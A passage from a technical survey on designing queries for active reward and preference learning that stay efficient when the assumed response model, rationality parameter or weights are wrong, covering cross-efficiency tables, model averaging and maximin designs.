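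Testing one departure from the standard model at a time is therefore not enough. If lapses and a higher β are both plausible, the combination needs its own column. The later sections on averaging and worst-case protection cover how to choose a query when the designer cannot settle on one column.

### Larger differences between models

Assuming the wrong formula for people's answers can matter as much as assuming the wrong value of β. *On the robustness of efficient experimental designs towards the underlying decision rule* (van Cranenburgh, Rose and Chorus, 2018) reports that designs built for a utility model were sometimes highly inefficient when a regret model described the choices better, and vice versa. The problem arises only in queries with three or more options, because the two models coincide for pairs.

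*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) includes a simulation that allows a comparison between linear and logistic designs. Simulated annotators answered 1,000 logistic queries about five weights. One method chose pairs using the full logistic information, and another used a linear approximation that leaves out the factor p(1 − p). Both drew annotators at random. When the methods picked one pair at a time, the linear design's covariance determinant was about 11 times as large as the logistic design's. The fifth root of that ratio implies that the linear design would need roughly 1.6 times as many queries to reach the same determinant. Purely random pairs gave a determinant about 4,600 times as large as the logistic design's, equivalent to needing roughly 5.4 times as many queries. When pairs were picked in batches of 50, the linear design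 would need about 2.5 times as many queries as the logistic design.

### Wrong β when choosing and when interpreting

A cross-efficiency table isolates the harm done by badly chosen queries. In practice, a system that assumes the wrong β uses it both to choose the query and to interpret the answer. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) separated these two uses in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. At that time, most systems set β to 1 or another fixed value regardless of the task.

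Ghosal and colleagues simulated a robot that moved around a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours and had to learn how much a person valued each colour. It could ask the person to compare two paths, ask them to demonstrate a path, or set off and let them stop it. The robot chose whichever request had the highest expected information gain. Each kind of feedback had its own true β. They ran four versions of the robot, using either the correct or the default β to choose requests, and either the correct or the default β to interpret the responses.

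In the main experiment, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. Using the correct β to choose requests was particularly important here because demonstrations were almost random and comparisons were very reliable. A robot that assumed the same default β for all three could not account for this difference.

They also tried a default β of 10 when the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The β used for interpretation then mattered more than in the main experiment, because the robot still mostly asked for demonstrations, the most reliable feedback available, but treated them as far more reliable than they were. In a third case, comparisons were the most reliable and the default again overestimated every β. The robot then needed the correct β to choose which feedback to request, and using the wrong β for interpretation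 again did more damage than in the main experiment.

The best kind of feedback can change with β even if β is the same for every kind. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were highly consistent, and comparisons when people were noisy. A noisy person who can demonstrate any path will often show one that reveals little about their preferences, whereas a comparison can limit them to two paths chosen to be informative.

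A user study supports fitting β to data. Seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards, and the system estimated β from four of the rewards, then tried to infer the fifth. The demonstrations were hard to give because the agent moved six steps a second and kept sliding if the person did nothing. Compared with assuming β = 1, fitting β improved the learned reward from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and, more clearly, when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people. The study also changed β in both roles at once, so the evidence for a separate effect on query choice comes from the simulations.

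Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when β is uncertain because of how the learner interprets mistakes. Suppose someone picks an option that is worse by one unit of reward. A learner with β = 1 gives that answer a probability of 27 percent under the true reward. With β = 10, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake nearly rules out the true reward.

This advice does not apply to choosing comparisons. In the two-value table above, guessing β too low required 2.35 times as many queries, while guessing it too high required 1.72 times as many. When the designer ignored a 10 percent lapse rate, the gap widened, with multipliers of 11.9 and 1.40. Designers may therefore do better to assume a higher β when spacing the options than when interpreting the answers, at least in problems that resemble the one-feature case.

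Liu and colleagues later gave each annotator a separate β for each topic, and proved that the annotator with the highest β is not always the most informative. In the one-feature example, for instance, if two options differ in reward by 2.40, an answer from an annotator with β = 2 carries only 42 percent as much information about w as one from an annotator with β = 1.

Liu and colleagues also tested errors in β. The true values lay between 0 and 2, and the selection rule used each value plus a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3. Decision quality stayed stable. Two features of the test may explain why this result looks more reassuring than Ghosal and colleagues' main experiment. All the errors were overestimates, which do less harm than underestimates when spacing comparisons. The system also had only comparisons to choose from, so a wrong β could not lead it to request the wrong kind of feedback.

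Two papers from 2026 vary β for different purposes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lowers it for comparisons that seem unreliable, so they count less when the system fits the reward. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot sets the β values before it asks, based on which features it expects the person to attend to, so a wrong expectation would also affect which query it chooses.

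### Wrong guesses about the weights

A designer also makes a guess about w. In research on consumer choice, *D-efficient or deficient?* (Walker, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested how far off that guess can be before an optimised design becomes worse than a random one.

Walker and colleagues simulated travellers choosing between a faster trip and a cheaper one. The only unknown was the value of time, which is how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. Each design contained 200 choices. Some designs were random, some were orthogonal (the features varied independently), and others were optimised for a value of $20 an hour. They then scored the designs at 15 true values of time from $0 to $100 an hour.

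The standard optimised design did best when the true value of time was between $10 and $30 an hour. Below $5 and above $40 it was among the worst, and above $50 its precision collapsed because its questions became too easy. Someone who values time at $20 an hour is indifferent about paying $10 to save half an hour, but people who value it at $60 all accept, so their answers reveal almost nothing. Averaging over a prior on the value of time helped if the prior was wide. With a standard deviation of $6, the design's precision collapsed at about the same value as the standard design's. With $12, it held up until about $80, much like the random design's.

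An orthogonal design performed best overall, after Walker and colleagues had removed every choice where one trip was both faster and cheaper. Such choices waste queries whatever the value of time, and a designer can remove them knowing only the signs of the weights. Walker and colleagues concluded that random designs arguably perform as well as any, and that optimised designs are worth using only with excellent prior information.

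Their follow-up on a real survey of Danish commuters' departure times gave less clear-cut results. They varied each true weight from a tenth of its assumed value to ten times that value. Some of the optimised design's standard errors tripled. When the weights on arriving early or late changed, a random design's standard errors changed similarly, so the increase came from the preferences becoming harder to measure rather than from the design. When the weight on cost increased, however, the optimised design had larger standard errors than the random one.

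An earlier study, *Experimental Designs for Environmental Valuation with Choice-Experiments* (Ferrini and Scarpa, 2005), reached a similar conclusion. Respondents chose between two policies for improving a rural landscape and no change. Ferrini and Scarpa compared four designs, simulating 550 surveys for each design at sample sizes of 100, 250 and 500. The simplest design used no guess about the weights. It paired each option in a standard orthogonal set with a competitor made by moving every feature to its next level. The other three were optimised for the logistic model, using a single guess at the weights, a vague prior or the results of a pilot.

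With the right model and good pilot information, the pilot-based design was the most accurate. For the most valuable landscape feature, its mean squared error was 18.6 with 100 observations and 4.2 with 500, compared with 22.1 and 8.1 for the simple design. In a second test, the simulated people's choices between "no change" and the two policies no longer followed the logistic model. The analysis used the new model, but the designs did not. The simple design was now the most accurate, and errors grew with the amount of information built into a design.

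### How wrong a guess can be

Optimised designs do much better in other studies. In one that Walker and colleagues review, two orthogonal designs had D-errors 2.1 and 7.4 times that of an optimised design, so they would need 2.1 and 7.4 times as many queries to match its precision. But that design was optimised using the correct weights. Walker and colleagues' own optimised design also did better when the true value was close to the one it assumed, so the studies differ mainly in how accurate they assume a designer's guesses will be.

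The one-feature example illustrates the size of the loss. Suppose one designer guesses that βw is 1 and always uses a difference of 2.40, while another draws differences uniformly at random between 0 and 6. The table shows how many queries each needs relative to the best design for the true βw.

| True βw | Optimised for βw = 1 | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 × | 1.6 × |
| 1 | 1.0 × | 1.7 × |
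| 2 | 2.4 × | 3.2 × |
| 3 | 11 × | 4.8 × |

The optimised query does better as long as the true value is between about 0.55 and 2.3 times the guess. The exact limits depend on the range of the random differences, but a factor of two is a useful rule of thumb. Walker and colleagues found a similar range, with the optimised design doing best when the true value was between 0.5 and 1.5 times the assumed value.

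Active reward learning has an advantage over a fixed survey here because it updates its guess about w after every answer. Walker and colleagues cite a survey design that also updated after every answer and performed as well as one built on the true weights. A single update may not be enough. When they used 50 or 200 of 1,000 responses for a first stage and optimised the questions for the rest, the survey did better than a one-stage design without guesses if the value of time was extreme, but worse if it was moderate.

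Updating w does not correct a wrong formula. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people whose preferences did not fit the learner's additive model, for example because they cared about features the learner could not see. The more such features there were, the less active and random queries differed in accuracy after 30 comparisons. Even without a deliberate mismatch, the active learner in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) only matched the same method with random queries, although it outperformed the active versions of most rival methods.

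### What the table leaves out

Every entry in a cross-efficiency table assumes that the analyst fits the true model to the answers. If the analyst fits the wrong one, extra queries may make the estimates more precise without bringing them closer to the truth. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* constructs a case in which a logistic model fitted to inattentive people's answers reverses their considered preferences. The table does not measure this kind of error, which the section on designing when no listed model is right covers.

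Walker and colleagues deliberately kept bias out of their experiment by offering a wide range of trade-offs between time and money. They cite two studies in which the estimated value of time changed when researchers restricted that range. One attributed the change to a model that ignored differences between people, and the other to preferences that shifted with the choices on offer.

A score based only on precision can miss much of a design's error because it leaves out bias, as Ferrini and Scarpa's results show. With 500 observations and the correct model, the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.95 under the simple design and 1.85 under the pilot-based design. Squaring the ratio gives a query multiplier of only 1.11. But the true value was 19.35, and the estimates averaged 21.4 under the simple design and 20.3 under the pilot-based design. With bias included, the simple design's mean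 squared error was nearly twice that of the pilot-based design. The simple design's estimates were just as far off on average with 100 observations, which is surprising for a correctly specified model.

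## Averaging the design criterion over several models

A cross-efficiency table may show that every specialised design does badly under some plausible model. The designer can then compromise with a model-averaged design, scoring each candidate under all the models and picking the one with the best weighted average. This design usually needs a few more queries than the best design for the true model, but far fewer than a design for a wrong model.

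### Building an averaged design

The designer starts with the pruned list of response models and proceeds in four steps:

1. Give each model m a weight πₘ, with the weights adding up to 1, and a best guess or a prior for its parameters.
2. Take a candidate design and compute its D-error under each model, averaging over that model's prior if it has one.
3. Multiply each D-error by the model's weight and add up the results: score = Σ πₘ Dₘ.
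4. Swap one query for another, recompute the score and keep the swap if the score falls. Repeat until no swap helps, then start again from another random design.

A free tool by van Cranenburgh and Collins automates this for utility and regret models. It lists every possible query, removes those in which one option is better on every feature, and swaps queries from the list into a random starting design.

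The designer can also average efficiencies instead of D-errors, in which case higher scores are better. In the one-feature example with w = 1, β is either 1 or 2. With equal weights, the score of a query with a speed difference of x is

½ h(x)/0.439 + ½ h(2x)/0.439

The averaged criterion is highest at x ≈ 1.57. This query is 80 percent efficient if β is 1 and 89 percent efficient if β is 2, so it takes 1.25 or 1.12 times as many queries as the best design for that β. A query specialised for the wrong β takes 1.72 times as many if β is 1 and 2.35 times as many if β is 2. The averaged query is also more efficient than splitting the budget equally between the two specialised queries, which is 79 percent efficient if β is 1 and 71 percent efficient if β is 2.

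Averaging helps more when errors compound. When lapses on 10 percent of queries were also possible, the query designed for β = 1 without lapses needed up to 11.9 times as many queries. With equal weights on all four combinations of β and lapses, the best difference is about 1.36, and the multipliers for β = 1 and β = 2 are 1.46 and 1.02 without lapses, and 1.22 and 1.26 with them. A designer who assumed β = 2 and no lapses would have done nearly as well, with a worst multiplier of 1.72, but could not have known that without the table.

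### Five models from the logit family

Rose and colleagues introduced model averaging to choice surveys. In their test case, each respondent answers 16 queries, choosing one of two options, each with four features, or neither. They considered five models. The first is the plain logistic model. The next two are the versions of mixed logit described earlier, with stable weights ("panel") or weights redrawn for every query ("cross-sectional"). The last two are panel and cross-sectional versions of an error-components model, which adds a shared random term to the two real options, so that a person who likes one more than expected tends to like the other more too.

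The design for the plain logistic model has a D-error of 0.0897 under that model. Under cross-sectional mixed logit its D-error is 0.2533, while the best design for that model achieves 0.1616. The first averaged design, which gives all five models equal weight, scores 0.0960 and 0.2132. Converted to query multipliers, the results are:

| Design built for | Logistic | Mixed, panel | Error components, panel | Mixed, cross-sectional | Error components, cross-sectional |
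|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.57 | 1.36 |
| Mixed, cross-sectional | 1.78 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1 | 1.35 |
| All five, equal weights | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| No model (better of two orthogonal designs) | 2.22 | 1.51 | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.69 |

Averaging requires 7 percent more queries if the plain logistic model is true, but it lowers the worst-case multiplier on the number of queries from 1.57 to 1.32. Rose and colleagues assumed different feature weights for each model, so these figures reflect differences in the weights as well as in the models' formulas.

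Simulation results were less favourable. Rose and colleagues generated 100 sets of answers for every combination of design, model and sample size, and measured how far the estimates fell from the truth. Under the logistic model, the averaged designs did very well, usually with smaller errors than even the design built for that model. Under panel mixed logit they did badly. With 500 respondents, the equal-weight design's mean squared error was 0.00099, against 0.00025 for the design built for that model, although the D-errors had implied a loss of only 5 percent. The averaged designs were also behind with 100 and 250 respondents, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A designer can check for such discrepancies by simulating answers from each model before using the design.

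### The computing cost

On a notebook computer of the time, Rose and colleagues needed about 400 seconds to evaluate one candidate design under all five models, compared with 0.0015 seconds under the logistic model alone. At those rates, the 5,000 candidates they tried for an averaged design would take 23 days to evaluate, while the 100,000 they tried for the logistic design would take two and a half minutes.

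The panel models take up nearly all of the computing time, because the designer must simulate the whole sequence of answers from thousands of respondents. Evaluating a design under the logistic model and the two cross-sectional models takes less than 0.2 seconds in total. Rose and colleagues suggest building the logistic design first and checking how it performs under the other models. The average then needs to include only the models under which that design performs badly. Here the designer could probably have left out both panel models, since the logistic design was already within 7 percent of the best under each.

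### Utility and regret

Van Cranenburgh and colleagues applied the same method to uncertainty about whether people maximise utility or minimise regret. Van Cranenburgh and Collins later measured the loss from averaging in a survey about travelling by bus, train or car. They tried seven pairs of weights, ranging from all the weight on regret to all the weight on utility, and ran the design search 15 times for each pair, for 12 hours each time.

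On average, designs optimised only for regret had D-errors 20 percent higher under the utility model than designs optimised for utility. Designs optimised only for utility had D-errors 35 to 37 percent higher under the regret model than designs optimised for regret. (There is a range because the paper gives the regret designs' average D-error as both 0.218 and 0.215.) Making up these differences would take the same percentages of extra queries. The best design with substantial weight on both models was within 3 percent of the best utility design and within 7 percent of the best regret design.

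That design was the best of 45, picked after the results were known, so a designer who runs the search once should expect a worse one. The specialised designs also varied, and the best robust design had slightly lower D-errors (0.228 under utility and 0.217 under regret) than the average specialised design (0.229 and 0.218). An unlucky search can therefore raise the D-error as much as covering a second model does, so running the search several times is worthwhile whichever criterion the designer uses.

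### Answer curves and missing interactions

In *Designs for Generalized Linear Models with Several Variables and Model Uncertainty*, Woods, Lewis and colleagues (2006) averaged the design criterion over possible answer curves, formula terms and weight values. They worked outside choice surveys, on experiments with yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a crystal forms.

In one example with two features, they were unsure whether the curve was probit or complementary log-log, and whether the formula needed an interaction, meaning a term for the product of the features. A household robot could face the same question if its owner minds high speed more when the arm is close to an obstacle. The efficiencies were:

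| True model | Averaged design | Probit design, no interaction | Probit design, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit, no interaction | 77% | 100% | 34% |
| Probit, with interaction | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Complementary log-log, no interaction | 64% | 99% | 24% |
| Complementary log-log, with interaction | 86% | 0% | 97% |

Using the wrong curve lowers efficiency by at most 3 percent when the terms are right. A design that leaves out a real interaction has zero efficiency, because its queries can't reveal the missing weight no matter how many are answered. Including an unnecessary interaction is less serious, but still triples or quadruples the number of queries needed. The averaged design needs at most 1.56 times as many queries as the best design for whichever of the four models is true. This suggests that a reward learner should put more effort into listing possible features and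 interactions than into choosing between similar noise curves.

Woods and colleagues also redesigned a food company's experiment on packing peeled potatoes, averaging over three formulas of increasing complexity. With 16 runs, the averaged design was 72 to 82 percent efficient under each formula, compared with 34 to 60 percent for the company's standard design. They then kept both designs fixed and varied the true weights. The averaged design was usually still more efficient under the two simpler formulas. Under the most complex one, averaging did not make up for poor guesses about the weights, and the standard design was typically just as good.

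If the weights are uncertain too, the designer has to choose which values to include. For an experiment with four features, Woods and colleagues compared averaging over the extreme values plus the midpoint, designing for the midpoint alone, and averaging over nine values spread evenly across the range. The nine evenly spread values generally gave the best designs, and the extremes plus the midpoint did worse than the midpoint alone. By the same logic, a designer who thinks β lies between 0.5 and 4 should include values throughout that range, not just 0.5 and 4.

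### When one model dominates the average

In a sum of D-errors, the models with the largest D-errors have the most influence on the total. In the equal-weight design of Rose and colleagues, the two cross-sectional models contribute 59 percent of the total score and panel mixed logit contributes 10 percent, although each model has a weight of 20 percent. Reducing the D-error by 10 percent under cross-sectional error components improves the score 3.5 times as much as reducing it by 10 percent under panel mixed logit.

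The imbalance can come from the scale of the weights alone. A D-error is a kind of average variance, so multiplying all the weights by two-thirds multiplies the D-error by four-ninths, or 0.44. In one example, Van Cranenburgh and Collins set the regret weights to two-thirds of the utility weights, and their robust design had D-errors of 0.039 for regret and 0.088 for utility, a ratio of 0.44. Although the two models were nominally weighted equally, utility therefore made up 69 percent of the score, for a reason unrelated to which queries are informative. They acknowledge the problem and suggest rescaling the weights repeatedly to correct for it.

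Averaging efficiencies removes the difference in scale. The designer must first find the best design for every model, but making a cross-efficiency table already requires this.

Woods and colleagues avoid this extra work by averaging logarithms. The logarithm of a design's efficiency is

log(efficiency) = log(lowest possible D-error) − log(D-error)

The lowest possible D-error under each model does not depend on the design being scored, so the design that minimises Σ πₘ log Dₘ also maximises the weighted average of log efficiency. The designer can therefore find it without knowing those lowest D-errors. In their tests, averaging logarithms and averaging efficiencies gave designs that performed about equally well. The choice also matters little in the β example, where taking logarithms moves the best difference only from 1.57 to 1.60.

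Averaging the logarithms of the efficiencies is a better default than averaging the efficiencies themselves, and the two methods can give very different designs when the models are far apart. If β is either 1 or 10, the average efficiency is highest at a difference of about 0.25. This is almost ideal for β = 10 but only 3 percent efficient for β = 1, where the designer would need about 30 times as many queries as with the best design. Averaging logarithms penalises very low efficiency much more heavily, and leads to a design in which about half the queries have a difference of 2.40 and half have a difference near 0.25. This design needs only about twice as many queries as the best one, whichever value of β is true. Averaging logarithms also rules out any design with zero efficiency under a listed model, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

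### Checking that the search has finished

Woods and Lewis, in *Continuous Optimal Designs For Generalised Linear Models Under Model Uncertainty*, prove a theorem that lets a designer check whether an averaged design is the best possible. For the logarithmic criterion, the designer computes for every possible query

T(query) = Σ πₘ vₘ xᵀ Iₘ⁻¹ x / kₘ

Under model m, vₘ x xᵀ is the information from that query, Iₘ is the average information per query in the current design, and kₘ is the number of weights. The design is optimal if no query has T above 1. Giving a small share of the budget to a query with T above 1 would improve the design.

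With one feature and β equal to 1 or 2, the test confirms that a single difference of 1.60 is best. T is 1 at that difference, 0.93 at 1.20 and 0.86 at 2.40. With β equal to 1 or 10, the best single difference is 0.41, but T is 5.6 at 2.40, so adding wider comparisons would improve the design.

The theorem treats a design as shares of the budget, so the designer must round these shares to whole numbers of queries. In an example with four features, Woods and Lewis found that the rounded design came close to the theoretical limit even for small experiments.

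### Choosing the weights on the models

The designer chooses the weights on the models partly by judgement, and this choice can change the design. The table shows how the query with the highest weighted average efficiency over β = 1 and β = 2 varies with the weight on β = 1.

| Weight on β = 1 | Best difference | Multiplier if β = 1 | Multiplier if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.31 | 1.53 | 1.01 |
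| 50% | 1.57 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 75% | 2.05 | 1.03 | 1.63 |

The simplest remedy is to repeat the search with several sets of weights. Rose and colleagues tried three sets, one of which halved the weight on each cross-sectional model to 10 percent and raised the weight on each panel model to 30 percent. The multiplier under cross-sectional mixed logit rose only from 1.32 to 1.36, and the multipliers under the other models changed by no more than 0.03, so the D-errors in that case were insensitive to the weights. If the design changes a lot with the weights, the designer can run a larger pilot or choose the design by its worst efficiency, as the next section describes.

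Fixed weights also assume that the choice of queries does not affect how people answer. An earlier study of 106 people by van Cranenburgh and colleagues suggested that a design built for regret might encourage people to minimise regret. *On the impact of decision rule assumptions in experimental designs* (van Cranenburgh, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 3,579 people in Germany, who chose between ways of protecting the coast from climate change. Some received a design built for utility, and others received an averaged design with half the weight on regret. The utility design did not make people's answers more consistent with utility maximisation. However, some queries favoured utility-like answers and others favoured regret-like answers. Two designs could therefore lead to different conclusions about which model is more common, even if the same people answered both.

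### Updating the weights during the queries

A fixed survey uses the same model weights from start to finish. A system that asks one query at a time can revise them after every answer, by keeping a joint belief about the model m and the reward weights w:

P(m, w | query, answer) ∝ P(answer | query, m, w) × P(m, w)

This is Bayes' rule again, applied to pairs of a model and a set of reward weights. A model's new weight is the total probability of the pairs that contain it.

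Moffat, Hainy and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments*, give an example with four models of how many prey a predator eats. Each model started with a probability of 25 percent. The true model's probability rose to 45 and then 62 percent after the first two simulated experiments, then fell to 52 and 47 percent after the next two, even though the estimate of how long the predator spends handling each prey kept getting more precise. A designer should therefore not drop a model after a few unfavourable answers.

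A tempting shortcut is to blend the models into one formula and use it as an ordinary response model:

P(answer | w) = Σ πₘ P(answer | m, w)

The blended formula describes a person who switches between models at random for every query. The system can learn w from it, but can never learn which model is true. This person differs from one who keeps the same model throughout in the same way that cross-sectional mixed logit differs from panel mixed logit.

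The designer thus has three ways to use expected information gain:

- **Averaged gain:** compute the information about w under each model separately, then take the weighted average.
- **Blended gain:** compute the information about w under the blended formula.
- **Joint gain:** compute the information about the model and w together.

Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, use joint gain to choose scientific experiments, and show that it splits into two parts:

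joint gain = information about the model + averaged gain

Joint gain therefore favours queries on which the models disagree, whereas averaged gain does not count information about which model is true. The three scores lead to similar queries when the models predict similar answers or when one model is already much more probable than the others. The chosen queries can differ greatly when the model is easier to learn than w.

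Suppose β is 1, w is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the lapse rate is equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent. The blended formula is then exactly the logistic model with a 10 percent lapse rate. Averaged gain is highest at a speed difference of about 1.5 metres per second, and blended gain at about 1.35. Joint gain is highest at the largest difference available. If that is 6 metres per second, the joint gain is 0.049 bits, compared with 0.032 bits at a difference of 1.5. Almost all of the 0.049 bits are about the lapse rate rather than w, because an attentive owner gives the same answer to such an easy question whether w is 1 or 2.

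If the owner keeps answering correctly, a system that maximizes joint gain asks about 18 easy queries before returning to queries about w, by which point the probability of no lapses has reached 87 percent. Knowing the lapse rate helps the system interpret later answers but does little to improve its choice of queries. Spacing the options for a 10 percent lapse rate requires only 6 percent more queries when the owner is attentive and β = 1 (see the earlier cross-efficiency table). With a limit of 50 queries, using 18 to learn the lapse rate would therefore not be worthwhile.

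If the designer cares only about w, a better rule is to keep the joint belief but score queries by their information about w alone. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2023) separates information about the quantity of interest from information about the other unknowns. It also describes negative interference, in which wrong beliefs about the other unknowns can push the estimate of the quantity of interest away from the truth. For example, if the learner wrongly believes that the owner never lapses, a query that looks informative in advance may make the estimate of w worse. For the first query, information about w alone equals blended gain. The two scores differ later because answers update the model probabilities in the joint belief but not in the blended formula.

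Experiments on joint gain give mixed results. Yuh and colleagues tested it on four sets of simulated scientific problems, where a language model proposed the formulas, and found that it led to better predictions than seeking information about only the model or only its parameters. *Knowing what to know* (2023) tested the same criterion in simulations where the aim was to identify the right model, and found no consistent advantage. *Online simulator-based experimental design for cognitive model selection* (2023) applies a similar criterion to experiments on human behaviour, minimising the expected uncertainty about the model and its parameters together. Yuh and colleagues' results support joint gain when the goal is to predict outcomes and both the formula and its parameters matter. In reward learning, the response model is usually only a means of finding w, so information about w alone is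 the more natural choice.

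## Protecting against the worst model on the list

Averaging requires a weight for every model, and the designer may have no good basis for choosing them. A maximin design does without weights. The designer scores each candidate design by its lowest efficiency over the listed models, and picks the design for which that figure is highest:

maximise, over designs, the minimum over models m of efficiency(design, m)

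The lowest efficiency is a guarantee: the design can't do worse than that if the true model is on the list.

### Why efficiencies rather than raw information

The designer could instead maximise the lowest raw information across the listed models. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) advises care with this criterion, because in models like the logistic the maximum achievable information depends on the unknown parameters. The noisiest model then tends to determine the design.

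Suppose the robot's owner either has β = 2 and never lapses, or has β = 1 and lapses on 10 percent of queries. With w = 1, the best query for the attentive owner gives 0.44 units of information about w, while the best query for the lapsing owner gives 0.27. Maximising the lowest information selects the lapsing owner's best query, a speed difference of 1.96 metres per second. If the owner is attentive, that query requires 1.50 times as many answers as necessary. Maximising the lowest efficiency, which is the information from each owner as a fraction of the most that owner could give, selects a difference of 1.54 metres per second. That query requires 1.10 times as many answers as necessary for either owner. It makes little sense to judge a design by how much information the lapsing owner gives, because no choice of queries could make that owner's answers very informative.

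### The guaranteed query for two values of β

Now suppose the owner never lapses and β is either 1 or 2. Between differences of 1.20 and 2.40, moving the options further apart raises the efficiency if β is 1 and lowers it if β is 2. The worst-case efficiency is therefore highest where the two efficiencies are equal, at a difference of about 1.66. This query is 84 percent efficient for both values, so a designer who uses it needs 19 percent more queries than one who knows β. A designer who guesses β wrongly could need 2.35 times as many as one who knows it.

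The averaged query from the previous section was almost the same, at 1.57. The choice of method hardly matters when the models are this close.

Adding lapses widens the gap a little. With all four combinations of β and lapses on the list, the maximin query has a difference of about 1.43. It needs 1.38 times as many queries as the best design when β is 1 and there are no lapses, or when β is 2 and there are lapses. In the other two cases it needs at most 1.16 times as many. The averaged query needs up to 1.46 times as many.

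### Least favourable weights

A maximin design is also a model-averaged design, for one particular set of weights. The argument has three steps:

1. An average can't be lower than its smallest term. For any weights on the models, a design's average efficiency is therefore at least as high as its lowest efficiency. It follows that the best average efficiency any design can reach under those weights is an upper limit on what any design can guarantee.
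2. Different weights give different limits. The least favourable weights are those that give the lowest limit.
3. At the least favourable weights, the limit equals the best possible guarantee. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies because splitting the budget between two designs is at least as efficient as the corresponding average of their efficiencies.

In the example with β equal to 1 or 2, the least favourable weights are about 56 percent on β = 1 and 44 percent on β = 2. Under these weights, no query has an average efficiency above 84 percent, so no design can guarantee more than 84 percent for both values of β. The query at 1.66 is 84 percent efficient for both values, so it is optimal. The designer can prove this without comparing the query with every alternative.

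With several features, the designer can use the test by Woods and Lewis from the previous section, but must now find the weights and give zero weight to any model under which the design does better than its minimum. Müller and Pázman proved a condition of this kind in 1998. *Power-optimal allocation in multi-arm cluster randomized trials* (2026) uses it to confirm that, in one special case, equal allocation across a trial's arms is the maximin design.

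The weights also show which models the design protects against. In the example with four combinations, they are about 63 percent on β = 1 without lapses, 37 percent on β = 2 with lapses, and zero on the other two. A designer who finds either of the combinations with positive weight far-fetched has reason to reconsider the list.

### Finding the design

Maximin designs are harder to compute than averaged ones. The lowest efficiency has a kink wherever one model replaces another as the worst, so algorithms that need a smooth function fail, as *Optimum design accounting for the global nonlinear behavior of the model* (2013) points out. That paper shows that a related maximin problem reduces to a linear programme, which standard software can solve, if the lists of parameter values and possible measurements are both finite. The one-feature problem does too, because the information from separate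 queries adds up.

A quicker option is to choose the design whose lowest efficiency in the cross-efficiency table is highest. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* gives such a table for a logistic curve with a slope of 0.5, 1 or 2 and an unknown constant. The constant could represent a habit of favouring whichever option comes first. The lowest efficiency is 6 percent for the design built for a slope of 0.5, 58 percent for a slope of 1, and 42 percent for a slope of 2. Choosing the design for a slope of 1 therefore guarantees at least 58 percent across the three slopes with no further computation. Searching for a compromise between the designs raises this to about 69 percent.

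Another shortcut in the same work is to draw many parameter values from a prior, find the best design for each, cluster the resulting queries, and ask the queries at the cluster centres equally often. This gives no guarantee, but it is fast when formulas for the individual designs are available.

### When one query is not enough

If β could be 1 or 4, the best single difference is about 1.11, which is only 52 percent efficient for both values. It is too small for an owner with β = 1 and too large for one with β = 4. Spending 45 percent of the budget on a difference of 2.4 and the rest on 0.6 guarantees 55 percent efficiency for both, although each difference suits one value and does little for the other. Adjusting the differences to 2.3 and 0.73 raises the guarantee to between 56 and 57 percent, which is the best possible.

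The advantage of splitting depends on how far apart the values are:

| Possible values of β | Best single query | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1.19 × the queries | no gain |
| 1 or 3 | 1.52 × | no gain |
| 1 or 4 | 1.92 × | 1.77 × |
| 1 or 10 | 5.2 × | 1.97 × |

One intermediate query does as well as any mixture when the ratio is no more than about three. Above that, designers should spread their queries. If there are only two possible values, splitting the queries evenly between them never requires much more than twice as many queries, since half are always nearly ideal.

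If β could lie anywhere between 1 and 4, the split built for the two ends still works, because it is more efficient for values in between than at the ends. If the range is 1 to 10, the best split for the two ends is only about 19 percent efficient at β = 3, because one set of queries is too easy and the other too hard. The designer then needs to add intermediate values to the list and include queries for them.

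*On the number of support points of maximin and Bayesian optimal designs* (Braess and Dette, 2007) proves that this pattern is general. Under conditions that hold for most common nonlinear models, the number of distinct measurements in a maximin design grows without limit as the range of the unknown parameter widens. If the number of measurements is fixed, a wide enough range leaves gaps between them, and efficiency collapses there. Adding measurements to fill the gaps reduces efficiency everywhere, but much more slowly.

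They computed designs for a decay curve, exp(−βx), where β lies between 1 and some upper limit. With a limit of 10, the maximin design uses two distinct values of x. It uses three with a limit of 40, four with 50, five with 100 and six with 200. At both ends of the range, the design is about 48 percent efficient for a limit of 10 and about 27 percent efficient for a limit of 200. Widening the range twentyfold therefore multiplies the total number of measurements needed at the ends by only about 1.8.

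Taken to the extreme, protecting against the worst case favours a design that uses no guess about the parameters. *Robustness of Optimal Designs for 2^2 Experiments with Binary Response* (2010) studied yes-or-no experiments with two features at two levels each. When the experimenter has no basis for guessing the parameters, giving all four combinations an equal share of the observations has the smallest worst-case loss of efficiency. Similarly, in Walker and colleagues' simulations, designs that used no guess about the value of time performed best when guesses were poor.

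### Guaranteeing a good recommendation

A designer may care less about the precision of w than about whether the machine does something good. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, choose queries to optimize the worst case of the final recommendation. Their main application is helping officials in Los Angeles choose a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. The system asks an official to compare about ten pairs of policies, then recommends one.

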